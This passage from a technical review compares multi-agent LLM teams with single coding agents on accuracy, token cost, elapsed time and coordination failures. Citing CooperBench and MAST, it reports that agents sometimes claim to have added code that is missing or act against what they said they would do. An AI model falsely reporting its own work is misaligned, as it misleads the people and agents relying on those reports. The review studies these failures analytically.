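The paper's best-known result is that adding agents no longer gives a net benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. As in the review inequality, a stronger agent leaves fewer errors to repair, while a team still uses part of its compute on coordination.

The number comes from the regression, in which the effect of adding agents depends on how well one agent does alone:

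effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236*z*

Here *z* is the single-agent success rate, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when *z* is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The individual models' results on SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. The three models that solved 40% of the tasks or fewer alone all improved in a centralised team, from an average of 20% to 37%. The other six, which solved at least 50% alone, all did worse in the team, falling from an average of 68% to 58%. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because with only 20 tasks, a model that was unlucky alone is likely to do better on another attempt, and a lucky one is likely to do worse.

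On Terminal-Bench, the centralised team did worse than a single agent even though the single-agent average was only 34.4%, which appears to contradict the threshold. But the whole loss came from the three models at 45% or above. The six models below 45% neither gained nor lost on average with the team. Office work is another exception, since the decentralised team raised the rate from 62.9% with a single agent to 66.4%.

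The 45% figure is also less certain than it looks. The 0.040 in the equation has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Varying that number alone within the interval could put the break-even point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The −0.236 looks significant at first (p = 0.004), but the p-value rises to 0.105 after an adjustment for dependence between configurations on the same benchmark, and to 0.084 after a separate correction for testing many effects at once. Kim and colleagues still call the saturation effect their most robust finding, because the term for the single-agent success rate stays significant after both corrections. That term's coefficient is positive (0.250), so it mainly shows that systems do better on tasks where one agent does well, not that extra agents become harmful.

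The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with four parameters instead of 20 reaches 0.360. The full version correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues tested it on three newer models doing web research, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best every time, when in fact a centralised or decentralised team always did.

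They also found that the threshold matched the outcome in 94% of 16 combinations of model and coding benchmark. Their detailed results reproduce this figure if only the best of the four teams is compared with the single agent. Below the threshold, this test is easy to pass, because at least one of four teams will often beat a single agent by luck.

This suggests that teams can help more where one agent often fails, but developers have no good reason to switch designs at exactly 45%.

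### Stronger single agents

The agents in Kim and colleagues' experiment are now well behind the best available. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and to 97% by September 2026, which leaves only 15 of the benchmark's 500 issues for a group to solve.

Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. In *SLR-Eval*, agents must find and correct flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and the best of 23 agents scored 0.447 out of 1. Researchers comparing teams with single agents have also moved to larger jobs, such as building a whole library. These jobs take longer than fixing one issue, and they often contain parts that different agents can write separately.

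### CAID

One of the stronger results for teams comes from Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*. Their system, CAID, has a manager and several engineers, and it borrows its working methods from human programming teams:

1. The manager works out which parts of the program depend on which others.
2. It assigns parts that are ready to be written to different engineers.
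3. Each engineer works in a separate copy of the project and tests its own code.
4. The manager merges the finished code into the main version. If two changes conflict, the engineer who submitted the conflicting code resolves the problem.
5. The manager updates the plan and assigns more work.

Geng and Neubig tested CAID on 16 Python libraries from Commit0, where agents fill in missing code until it passes the tests, and on 20 research papers from PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a paper's results. CAID had four engineer agents on Commit0 and two on PaperBench. The single agent used the same underlying software and model.

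| Benchmark and model | One agent | CAID | Gain in points | CAID's cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 6.0 | 4.3× |
| Commit0, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.9× |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 14.7 | 2.8× |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 6.1 | 2.0× |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 7.4 | 1.7× |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 2.4× |

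The paper's largest gains, 14.7 and 25.6 points, both come from MiniMax 2.5, the weakest model on its own. Much of the improvement on PaperBench came from producing something the grader could credit at all, because the single MiniMax agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. The other gains are between 3.6 and 7.4 points.

Geng and Neubig used one-sided significance tests, which test only whether CAID was better. With two-sided tests, the improvement on Commit0 remains significant for Claude (p ≈ 0.01) and MiniMax (p ≈ 0.01), but the improvement on PaperBench is significant only for MiniMax. Claude's gains are still interesting because its single-agent scores were already above 45%.

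CAID had a larger budget in every comparison. To test whether this explained its lead, Geng and Neubig raised the single agent's limit from 100 iterations to 200. The scores barely improved, and some fell. This is evidence that letting one agent run longer does not replace dividing the work, but the higher limit could only affect runs that reached the old one. With Claude, eight of the 16 runs on Commit0 had used all 100 iterations, compared with two of the 20 on PaperBench.

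A better control would have been several fresh single-agent attempts with the same total budget as CAID. On Commit0, the agents already have the tests, so software could have selected the attempt that passed the most.

Scores fell when the engineer agents running on Claude all edited one copy of the project instead of separate copies, with only instructions to keep their work apart. The score dropped from 59.1 to 56.1 on Commit0 and from 63.3 to 55.5 on PaperBench, below the single agent's 57.2. Members of a group chat often share one set of files too, but they take turns, so they are less likely to overwrite each other's work.

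The manager's choices also had a large effect. In one run on a machine-learning library, the manager never assigned a file that many other parts needed, and the program passed 8.7% of the tests. When it assigned that file in another run, the program passed 34.3%. Adding engineers didn't solve such problems. On a simulation library, four engineers reached 92.1%, but eight reached only 44.3% after the manager had several of them edit the same file.

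### Scientific data analysis

Teams also did well on scientific programming. In *ST-Bench*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 data-analysis tasks from published earth-science research. They took five methods that automatically design teams of agents, trained each method in two ways, and ran all the systems on GPT-5. Nine of the ten resulting set-ups beat the cheapest single-agent baseline, and the best had nearly three times its score.

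Most of this gain came from the teams returning realistic numbers for more queries, since a query without them earns no credit. When a team and the single agent both returned realistic numbers, the numbers were of similar quality. The best team took about four times as long as the single agent, but a faster team achieved most of the gain in less than twice the single agent's time.

A single agent might have closed part of the gap if a check had rejected missing or placeholder results and made it try again. Cheng and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence for automatically designed workflows than for conversation between agents.

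### Parallel subagents at equal cost

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared a team with one agent at several levels of spending. They had OpenAI's coding product Codex build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start subagents that worked in parallel. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent receives only a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it also receives a working version of the program that it can run, but not the source code.

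| Benchmark and model | One agent: tests passed | With subagents: tests passed | Cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8× |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2× |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1× |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6× |

The subagents raised the average score slightly every time. With GPT-6.1 Sol, more than half of the gain came from one task on which the lone agent did unusually badly. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about seven points on average, more than any gain in the table.

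On these randomly chosen tasks, the single agent matched or beat the team at equal cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team took the lead only after spending about four times what a single agent normally spent.

On 16 of the hardest ProgramBench tasks, however, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score of 56.4% by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Lyu, Yin and Zhang suspected that the single agent was stopping before it had properly checked its work. They added one sentence to its instructions, telling it to try out the working program's commands and options before writing any code, then check its own program against what it had recorded. This raised the single agent's score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%.

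One task was to rebuild a tool for managing database structures. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone, 77% with subagents and 75% with the extra sentence. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added two points. Across all 16 hard tasks, the average benefit of subagents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The extra sentence didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, perhaps because this model already worked for longer before stopping.

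This suggests that part of a team's benefit comes from more checking. A pair can get some of that benefit from better instructions if it has something reliable to check against. Here the agents could compare their programs with a working one, which most developers don't have.

The evidence for teams is stronger on very long jobs. Lyu, Yin and Zhang chose three hard ProgramBench tasks and told the agents to keep working until their time ran out, up to 20 hours for the single agent. At equal cost, the team did clearly better on one task, slightly better on another, and worse on the third. On the task where the team did clearly better, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team split its program into 22 files.

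The team's advantage came partly from starting with fresh conversations. A single agent made faster early progress when the researchers cleared its history every three hours but left its code in place. In one case, an agent that kept its history spent an hour on the only open item in its notes, while agents that started fresh looked at other features and soon passed 10 to 20 more tests. A group chat with a shared transcript doesn't offer this benefit by default.

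### One agent in every role

If a group's agents all run on the same model, one agent can take every role. It writes a program under the coder's instructions, reviews it under the critic's, and then returns to the coder's. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives the conditions under which this produces the same conversation as a team.

A language model's reply depends on its instructions and the text it reads. If the software gives one agent the same instructions and text that the critic would have received, and the model is the same, then the possible replies and their probabilities are also the same. The reply becomes part of the text for the next step, where the same reasoning applies, and so on until the conversation ends. The possible conversations and their probabilities are therefore the same whether the software treats the speakers as one agent or four.

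The proof assumes that the tools return the same results for the same inputs, that the choice of speaker depends only on the visible conversation and the tools' results, and that both systems use the same randomness or none. A group chat with a shared transcript and one underlying model can come close to meeting these conditions. The manager chooses the speaker through another model call, which the single agent can also make.

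The proof assumes that each new role's instructions replace the previous role's, but the single agent in the experiments kept one growing conversation and received the new instructions at the end of it. The experiments therefore had to test whether this version, which uses less compute, worked as well.

On seven benchmarks, including the coding sets HumanEval and MBPP, one agent generally matched teams built on the same model, at a lower cost. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini and the coding problems were short, so the results don't show whether one agent would also match a team on tasks that take hours. Still, they show that a team's success doesn't prove it needed separate agents. The useful part may be the order of the steps, such as writing, testing and reviewing, which one agent can also follow.

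*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar result for writing review comments and revising code in response to them. Single agents performed about as well as teams with specialists for different aspects of quality, and sometimes better. These tasks are closer to a critic's job than fixing a GitHub issue is, so the result weakens the case for giving each kind of review to a different agent.

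Dividing a task can also lose information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two designs on questions that require several linked facts, with an equal budget of thinking tokens. The single agents consistently matched or beat the teams. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If an agent reads a context *X* and writes a message *M* based only on it, the message can't carry more information about the answer *Y* than the context did:

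*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Even a shared transcript omits details that an agent read in a file but never put in a message. However, the inequality describes only how much information is available, and a model may work better from a short, accurate message than from a long context. That would fit the faster progress that Lyu, Yin and Zhang saw after clearing an agent's history.

A single agent is also not equivalent to a team when the team's agents have private information or run on different models. A critic on a different model might notice mistakes that the coder's model tends to miss, and a single model can't reproduce this by changing its instructions. So far, the evidence that mixing models helps is weak. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* found that a single model could match one automatically designed team that combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

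Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams that mixed models on web research. The centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored two points higher. Most of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so the researchers didn't test whether two equally capable models from different companies would catch more of each other's programming errors.

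## What the extra agents cost in tokens and time

Most of the tokens a group chat uses are input tokens, whether its agents run on one model or several. Each agent reads the whole shared transcript before replying, and a manager that uses a model also reads it before choosing each speaker.

### The cost of a shared transcript

Suppose every model call begins with *s* tokens of instructions and task, and every message adds *m* tokens. The first speaker reads *s* tokens, the second *s* + *m*, the third *s* + 2*m*, and so on. If a conversation has *T* turns and each needs a model call, the speakers' total input is

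*T*·*s* + *m*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a long conversation almost quadruples the tokens it uses. The manager's reading adds about the same number again. Call counts, such as those from the 2023 pilot, don't show this growth because a late call can involve several times as many input tokens as an early one.

For example, suppose *s* = 1,000, *m* = 500 and the conversation stops after 12 messages. In a pair, the coder writes six of the messages and the executor writes the other six without a model. The coder's input grows by 1,000 tokens per call, from 1,000 to 6,000, for a total of 21,000. The executor runs six programs, so each attempt uses an average of 3,500 input tokens.

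Suppose a group cycles through coder, critic and executor, so that in 12 messages it completes four cycles and runs four programs. The coder and critic together read 28,000 tokens. The manager reads another 45,000, or 62% of the group's input, to name the next speaker 12 times. Each attempt therefore uses 18,250 input tokens, about five times as many as the pair's. The critic may improve each attempt, but one reviewed attempt would have to be worth about five of the pair's to justify the extra tokens.

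### Ways to reduce the reading

The table shows what three changes would save in this example, alone and combined. The figures are input tokens per executed attempt. Where the provider caches text, each cached token counts as a tenth of a token.

| Arrangement | Pair | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, model-chosen speakers in the group | 3,500 | 18,250 |
| Programmed speaker selection | 3,500 | 7,000 |
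| Last three messages only | 2,167 | 11,125 |
| Prompt caching | 1,250 | 5,875 |
| Prompt caching and last three messages only | 1,417 | 6,963 |
| Prompt caching and programmed speaker selection | 1,250 | 3,288 |

A programmed selection rule removes all 45,000 of the manager's tokens, and a transition graph can remove some of them. If the model has to choose only after the critic speaks, and only between the coder and the executor, the manager reads 17,000 tokens and the group's usage falls to 11,250 tokens per attempt.

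Prompt caching reuses the provider's earlier processing when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a previous one. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that cached input costs roughly a tenth of the normal rate and that caching can cut response times by up to 80%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from three providers on long agent tasks and found savings of 41% to 80%.

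In the example, caching saves 64% for the pair and 68% for the group, so the group still costs almost five times as much per attempt. One reason is that the coder's and critic's prompts usually begin with different instructions, so neither agent can reuse the other's cache. A developer could let them share a cache by putting the shared transcript before the role's instructions. A single agent that takes every role in one growing conversation reuses the cache across roles automatically.

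Shortening the transcript works less well with caching. If each agent receives only the last three messages, the text after its instructions changes on every turn and no longer matches the cache. This costs 19% more than caching alone. After about 25 messages, shortening costs less, because the cost of rereading the full transcript grows with the square of the conversation's length, even at the discounted price.

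A short transcript can also leave out important information. In the share-price conversation, the user's answer about the sale date would have been removed before the critic's final check. A developer can prevent this by always keeping the user's messages.

Summarising old messages instead of deleting them also uses tokens. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentDiet, in which a second model compresses a coding agent's history. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, AgentDiet reduced total tokens by 21%, but output rose from 12,000 to 72,300 tokens per issue. If all calls were billed at the same rates, with output at three times the price of new input and cached text at a tenth of that input price, the bill would rise by about 60%.

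Reducing the number of turns was more effective. In the same study, telling the agent not to run code saved 19% to 44% of the tokens, depending on the model and benchmark, without significantly changing the number of issues solved. Sepidband and colleagues' own method has the agent plan a change on a diagram of the function's possible execution paths, make the edit, and stop once the new diagram matches the plan. With Haiku, this saved about two-thirds of the tokens on SWE-bench Verified. The success rate changed by less than five percentage points in every test, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest loss.

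### Measurements by role and phase

*Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) recorded ChatDev's token use on 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. Code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for the initial coding and 2.4% for design. The review figure includes the programmer's revisions as well as the reviewer's comments.

Input made up 53.9% of ChatDev's tokens, visible output 24.4%, and hidden reasoning 21.6%. Salim and colleagues call the input a "communication tax", but output and reasoning together may have cost more. If their tokens were priced at three times the input rate, they would make up about 72% of the bill.

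In some systems, the agent that directs the work uses the most tokens. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, measured token use in two multi-agent frameworks on software development, program repair and security flaw detection. In AgentOrchestra, the planning agent used about two-thirds of the tokens on every task. OWL pairs a "user" agent with an assistant, and the user agent used between 81% and 94% of the tokens. These agents do more than choose speakers, but their large shares suggest that developers should examine the manager's token use before the coder's.

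A single coding agent also uses many tokens on rereading. In Sepidband and colleagues' tests, Claude Code with Haiku used an average of 3.7 million tokens per SWE-bench Pro issue, and 98% of them came from the cache. About two-thirds of the total came after the agent's first substantial edit, as it reread files, inspected its changes and ran tests. A well-equipped pair can therefore use far more than the 21,000 tokens in the example, and adding a critic that reads the same history could greatly increase the total.

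*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that cached input was the largest part of the dollar cost in every phase when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on SWE-bench Verified. Eight models each worked on every issue four times. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often, so much of the extra spending probably went on repeated work.

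### The price of a solved task

The cost per solved task is the average cost per task divided by the success rate. If a pair solves 71.6% of tasks, even a group that solves every task solves only 1.4 times as many, so its cost per solved task can be lower only if it costs less than 1.4 times as much to run.

Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review was well above this limit on SWE-bench Verified. It used about 4.5 times the baseline's tokens and solved 18 more issues, so each additional issue took as many tokens as about 97 baseline attempts, compared with the baseline's average of 1.4 attempts per solved issue. Those tokens might still cost less than paying a programmer to fix the issue.

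Token totals can be misleading about cost when systems benefit differently from caching. On program repair, Yin and colleagues report that OpenHands, a single coding agent, read 664 million tokens and cost $54.48. AgentOrchestra read only 100 million but cost $64.05, close to what it would have cost without caching. The single-agent frameworks also repaired more issues than the multi-agent ones in all 12 software projects tested. The same study's dollar figures for software development are harder to use because OpenHands' reported cost is lower than the price of its output tokens alone.

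*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner paired with an agent that carried out the plan, both running on the same model. With one model, the single agent succeeded on 78.7% of 729 office-software tasks and the pair on 78.8%. The single agent cost less, at $1.22 per task, or $1.55 per success. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the planner raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points on one business system, where many tasks involved creating several linked records. The planner was therefore more useful on some kinds of work than on average.

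Two other figures are easy to misread. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of 11 coding agents, cites an estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as chat. Ordinary chat doesn't search files or run code, so the estimate doesn't show how many more tokens a team uses than a single coding agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but the total, which the developer pays for, kept rising as the teams grew.

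### Elapsed time

The agents speak one at a time, so they can't save time by working in parallel. Suppose the coder and critic each take ten seconds to reply, the executor takes five, and the manager takes two to choose a speaker. The pair makes its six attempts in 90 seconds, or 15 seconds each, while the group makes four in 124 seconds, or 31 seconds each.

These timings are invented, but generating text does take up most of a coding agent's time. *Second Thought* (2026) timed a single agent on 50 SWE-bench Pro issues. The median issue took 256.9 seconds, including 168.7 seconds of generating text and 71.6 seconds of running tools. Letting the agent think ahead while its tools ran reduced the median to 229 seconds. A critic could also review a program while the executor runs it, but an ordinary group chat doesn't allow this. Reviewing during the run would also mean the program runs before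 the critic has approved it.

Parallel work has costs of its own. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, compare the time for one agent to complete several subtasks with the time for separate agents to do them at once:

serial time = sum of the subtask times

parallel time = longest subtask time + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the time agents spend finding information the orchestrator already has. Alignment is the time needed to make their outputs fit together. If three files take four, three and three minutes to write, one agent needs ten minutes. Three agents working in parallel need four minutes plus these overheads, so they finish sooner only if the overheads are below six minutes.

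Lin and colleagues measured output speed on nine large writing and programming jobs. Five of six existing multi-agent systems produced fewer words per second than Claude Code alone. MetaGPT averaged 13.6 words per second and Claude Code 17.2, although MetaGPT was slightly faster on the four purely software jobs, at 11.1 against 10.7. A system can score higher on this measure by writing a longer program, which isn't necessarily a better one.

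SquidAgent's developers report that it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average, with similar quality scores. The system gives each worker a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, writes down shared conventions in advance, and uses parallel workers only when the estimated serial cost is at least 1.9 times the parallel cost. In a test on four writing and data-analysis jobs, always using parallel workers instead lowered the output rate by 32%.

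A developer can also save time by running several complete teams on the same task and stopping when the first one finishes. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* found that this reduced waiting without lowering the completion rate. Running teams in parallel uses more tokens, since the other teams also work until the first one finishes. The method would work equally well with several pairs.

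### Adding agents only when needed

Developers can save tokens and time on average by starting with a pair and bringing in a group only if the pair's answer fails a check. Suppose the pair uses 1 unit of either, the group uses 5, and 70% of the pair's answers pass. The average is then 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 units, half of what always using the group would take. But the check must catch the errors that the group could fix. If it only tests whether the program runs, the faulty share-price program will pass and the critic will never review it.

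Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation*, use the agents' own confidence as the check. Their system, DebateCoder, works as follows:

1. Three agents, representing a user, a technical expert and a quality tester, each write a plan and rate it from 0 to 100.
2. If the average rating is above 95, the system skips the debate. Otherwise, the agents read one another's plans and revise them, continuing until the average passes 95 or they have completed three rounds, counting the initial plans.
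3. Another agent merges the plans, and a coder writes the program.
4. If the program fails the sample tests, a reviewer explains the fault and a debugging agent repairs it.

Zhang and colleagues tested DebateCoder with Pangu-1B, a very small model. On HumanEval, DebateCoder solved 70.1% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for MapCoder, an earlier multi-agent system, and 59.2% for a single direct attempt. It averaged 8.12 model calls per problem, 35% fewer than MapCoder's 12.45.

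DebateCoder made fewer calls than MapCoder but used about twice as many tokens in total. Its input averaged 29,700 tokens per problem, compared with MapCoder's 9,400, because its agents read one another's plans. It used about 20 times as many tokens as one direct attempt for an 11-point gain, so a comparison with several direct attempts would have been useful. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the confidence check, because DebateCoder and MapCoder differ in many other ways. Even when the check skips the debate, the system needs at least five calls to write three plans, merge them and produce a program.

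A system can also choose the team before the agents start work. *AgentConductor* (2026) gives the agents more connections on harder programming problems. On APPS, a collection of coding problems, it was more accurate than six other ways of designing workflows and used fewer tokens.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between a single agent and a team based on the code that the task will affect. The system counts the relevant files and measures how strongly they depend on one another. It sends a change to one isolated file to a single agent, and can send a change across many files to a team.

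The system also limits each agent's tokens, time, tool calls and retries. Before any model call, it checks that the agents' combined limits fit within the total budget. For example, limits of 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000 tokens add up to 160,000, which fits within a budget of 500,000. Such limits are useful because models predict their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual use, and all the models tended to underestimate. A limit doesn't reduce the resources a task needs, however, so an agent that reaches it may stop with the work unfinished.

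Talluri and colleagues report that choosing a team by reading the code's structure, rather than by looking for keywords in the request, reduced wrong choices from 30.1% to 8.2%. They say they measured this on 150 tasks, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 150. They also report that, in a simplified simulation of coding work, their system used an average of about 6,000 tokens per job and solved four of ten invented issues. They contrast this with 50,000 to 120,000 tokens for unrestricted single agents, but the simulation leaves out much of the file reading and testing that makes real repairs use so many tokens. Any saving on real projects is therefore still unknown.

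*RoboTeam* (2026) provides a clearer measurement, from robot control. It used GPT-6.1 Sol to control groups of robot arms and tested a system that adds agents only when they can share the work. Teams that always used several agents needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens and were 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast on a typical task. A single agent took 1.6 times as long in total as the adaptive system. All the designs completed a similar number of tasks.

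## How coordination breaks down

A group chat can return a faulty program no matter how many tokens it uses. The agents may repeat a finished step, overlook an objection, or approve code that nobody has tested properly. These failures can start in how a developer sets up the group, how the agents communicate, or how the group checks its result.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses these three groups in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. Experts developed the definitions by reading traces (full records of runs) and labelling what went wrong. When experts labelled the same traces separately, their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A language model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, then labelled a much larger collection.

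The proportions below come from 1,642 traces of seven frameworks, including AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT. The table leaves out three rare failure modes, and the examples show what each listed failure could look like in the share-price group.

| Where it arises | Failure mode | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% | The engineer posts the same program again |
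| Set-up | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | The critic keeps commenting after the file is correct |
| Set-up | Disobeying the task | 11.8% | The program uses 60 days of prices instead of 30 |
| Set-up | Losing conversation history | 2.8% | The engineer forgets the user's answer about the dates |
| Between agents | Acting against stated reasoning | 13.2% | The engineer agrees to compare the dates, then doesn't |
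| Between agents | Drifting from the task | 7.4% | The agents discuss which shares to buy |
| Between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Nobody asks what to do if the high came first |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The engineer revises the program but skips the critic's point |
| Checking | Checking wrongly | 9.1% | The critic approves the $4,000 profit |
| Checking | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | The critic confirms only that the program runs |
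| Checking | Stopping too early | 6.2% | The chat ends before the program has saved the file |

The shares for all 14 modes add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of the recorded failures, not of runs. They also don't show that teamwork caused the failures, since a single agent can repeat a step, misread a task or skip a test. Only two modes, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information from it, strictly require a second agent, and together they account for less than 3% of the failures. Many of the others may be ordinary weaknesses of the underlying models.

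### Failures in the set-up

Set-up failures make up 44.2% of the total. Nearly two-thirds of them are repeated steps or agents that don't recognise when to stop.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy, classifies repeated steps, lost history and conversations that start over as failures of teams with a shared process. It suggests they are unlikely where each agent keeps its own context. A group chat has a shared process, so all three can occur there. Shortening the transcript to save tokens makes lost history more likely.

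Failing to recognise that they should stop was twice as common among agents as stopping too early. The pair had all the termination failures in the 2023 pilot, so the problem isn't limited to large groups. The stopping rules described earlier can end a run that goes on too long, but they can't repair the program.

Failure to follow the task is harder for software to detect. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, the user wanted a chess game that accepted standard notation, such as "Qd4", but ChatDev wrote one that took pairs of coordinates.

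Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems, first by improving the prompts and then by changing how the agents worked together. The table shows the success rates.

| System and tasks | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, small software projects | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
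| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The original AG2 system was close to a pair, with a student agent and an assistant that could run Python. The better prompt was more clearly organised and had a section on verifying the answer. The new structure had three agents: one solved the problem without tools, one wrote and ran code, and a verifier reviewed the discussion and was the only agent that could end it.

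With GPT-4, the larger team gained less than one percentage point, well within the variation between repeated runs. The better prompt gained five points without adding an agent. With GPT-4o, the two changes worked about equally well. These are mathematics problems, but the result is similar to Lyu, Yin and Zhang's finding that one extra sentence gave a single coding agent much of the benefit of subagents.

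In ChatDev, lower-ranking roles sometimes ended a discussion before the senior role agreed, so the new prompts allowed only the senior role to end it. The new structure replaced ChatDev's fixed sequence with a loop that ran until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program had satisfied every review, or until the loop reached a limit.

The loop raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 points, from eight of 32 projects to 13, the largest gain in the table. But even if those 13 included all eight of the original successes, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The loop also allowed more attempts, and the experiment had no control with the same number of attempts and no reviewers. ChatDev still failed on 19 projects, so better prompts and a better order of work fixed only some of its problems.

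### Failures between agents

The most common failure between agents is that an agent's actions don't match what it said it would do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such failures reduce performance, using a single-agent baseline that MAST lacks.

CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries, and each task is to add two new features to the same version of a library. In the team condition, two coding agents add one feature each, working in separate copies of the code, and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features. The solo agent amounts to a well-equipped pair of agents, and the team to two such pairs working side by side.

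Teams running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The detailed counts put the teams slightly higher, at 28% for GPT-5 (48% solo) and 26% for Claude (47% solo). All five models in the experiment did worse as a team than alone. A lack of computation is unlikely to explain the gap, because each agent was allowed 100 actions, which gave a team twice as many as a solo agent.

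The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. With GPT-5, messages raised the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary merge from 13.9% to 20.4%. But many conflicts were simple enough for software to resolve automatically, and after it did, the success rate was 27.9% with or without messages.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. Messages helped the agents avoid overlapping edits. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5% when it did not. But two changes that merge cleanly can still rest on incompatible assumptions.

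One task was to add two options to a function that sorts items into groups. The first agent's option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same value, which they should have by default. The second agent's option reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent then reported the wrong default for the first agent's option. Neither agent noticed, and the task failed.

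Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a parameter that was missing from its code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as an unanswered direct question.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell further as the team grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, some of this decline was inevitable, because more features had to work at once. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two would imply about 83% for each, and therefore 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

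### From separate workspaces to a group chat

CooperBench tests peers without a manager, so its results don't transfer directly to a group chat. In a typical programming group, only the engineer writes the program, so there is nothing to merge. The critic can read the code in the shared transcript rather than rely on the engineer's description, and the executor can run the code and reveal that a parameter the engineer promised doesn't exist. Agreeing on what the program should do is just as important as it is among peers.

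The benchmark also deliberately gives agents overlapping work. In 77.3% of the tasks, even the human-checked solutions for the two features conflict. A competent manager might give both features to one coder or, like CAID's manager, delay one piece of work until another is finished.

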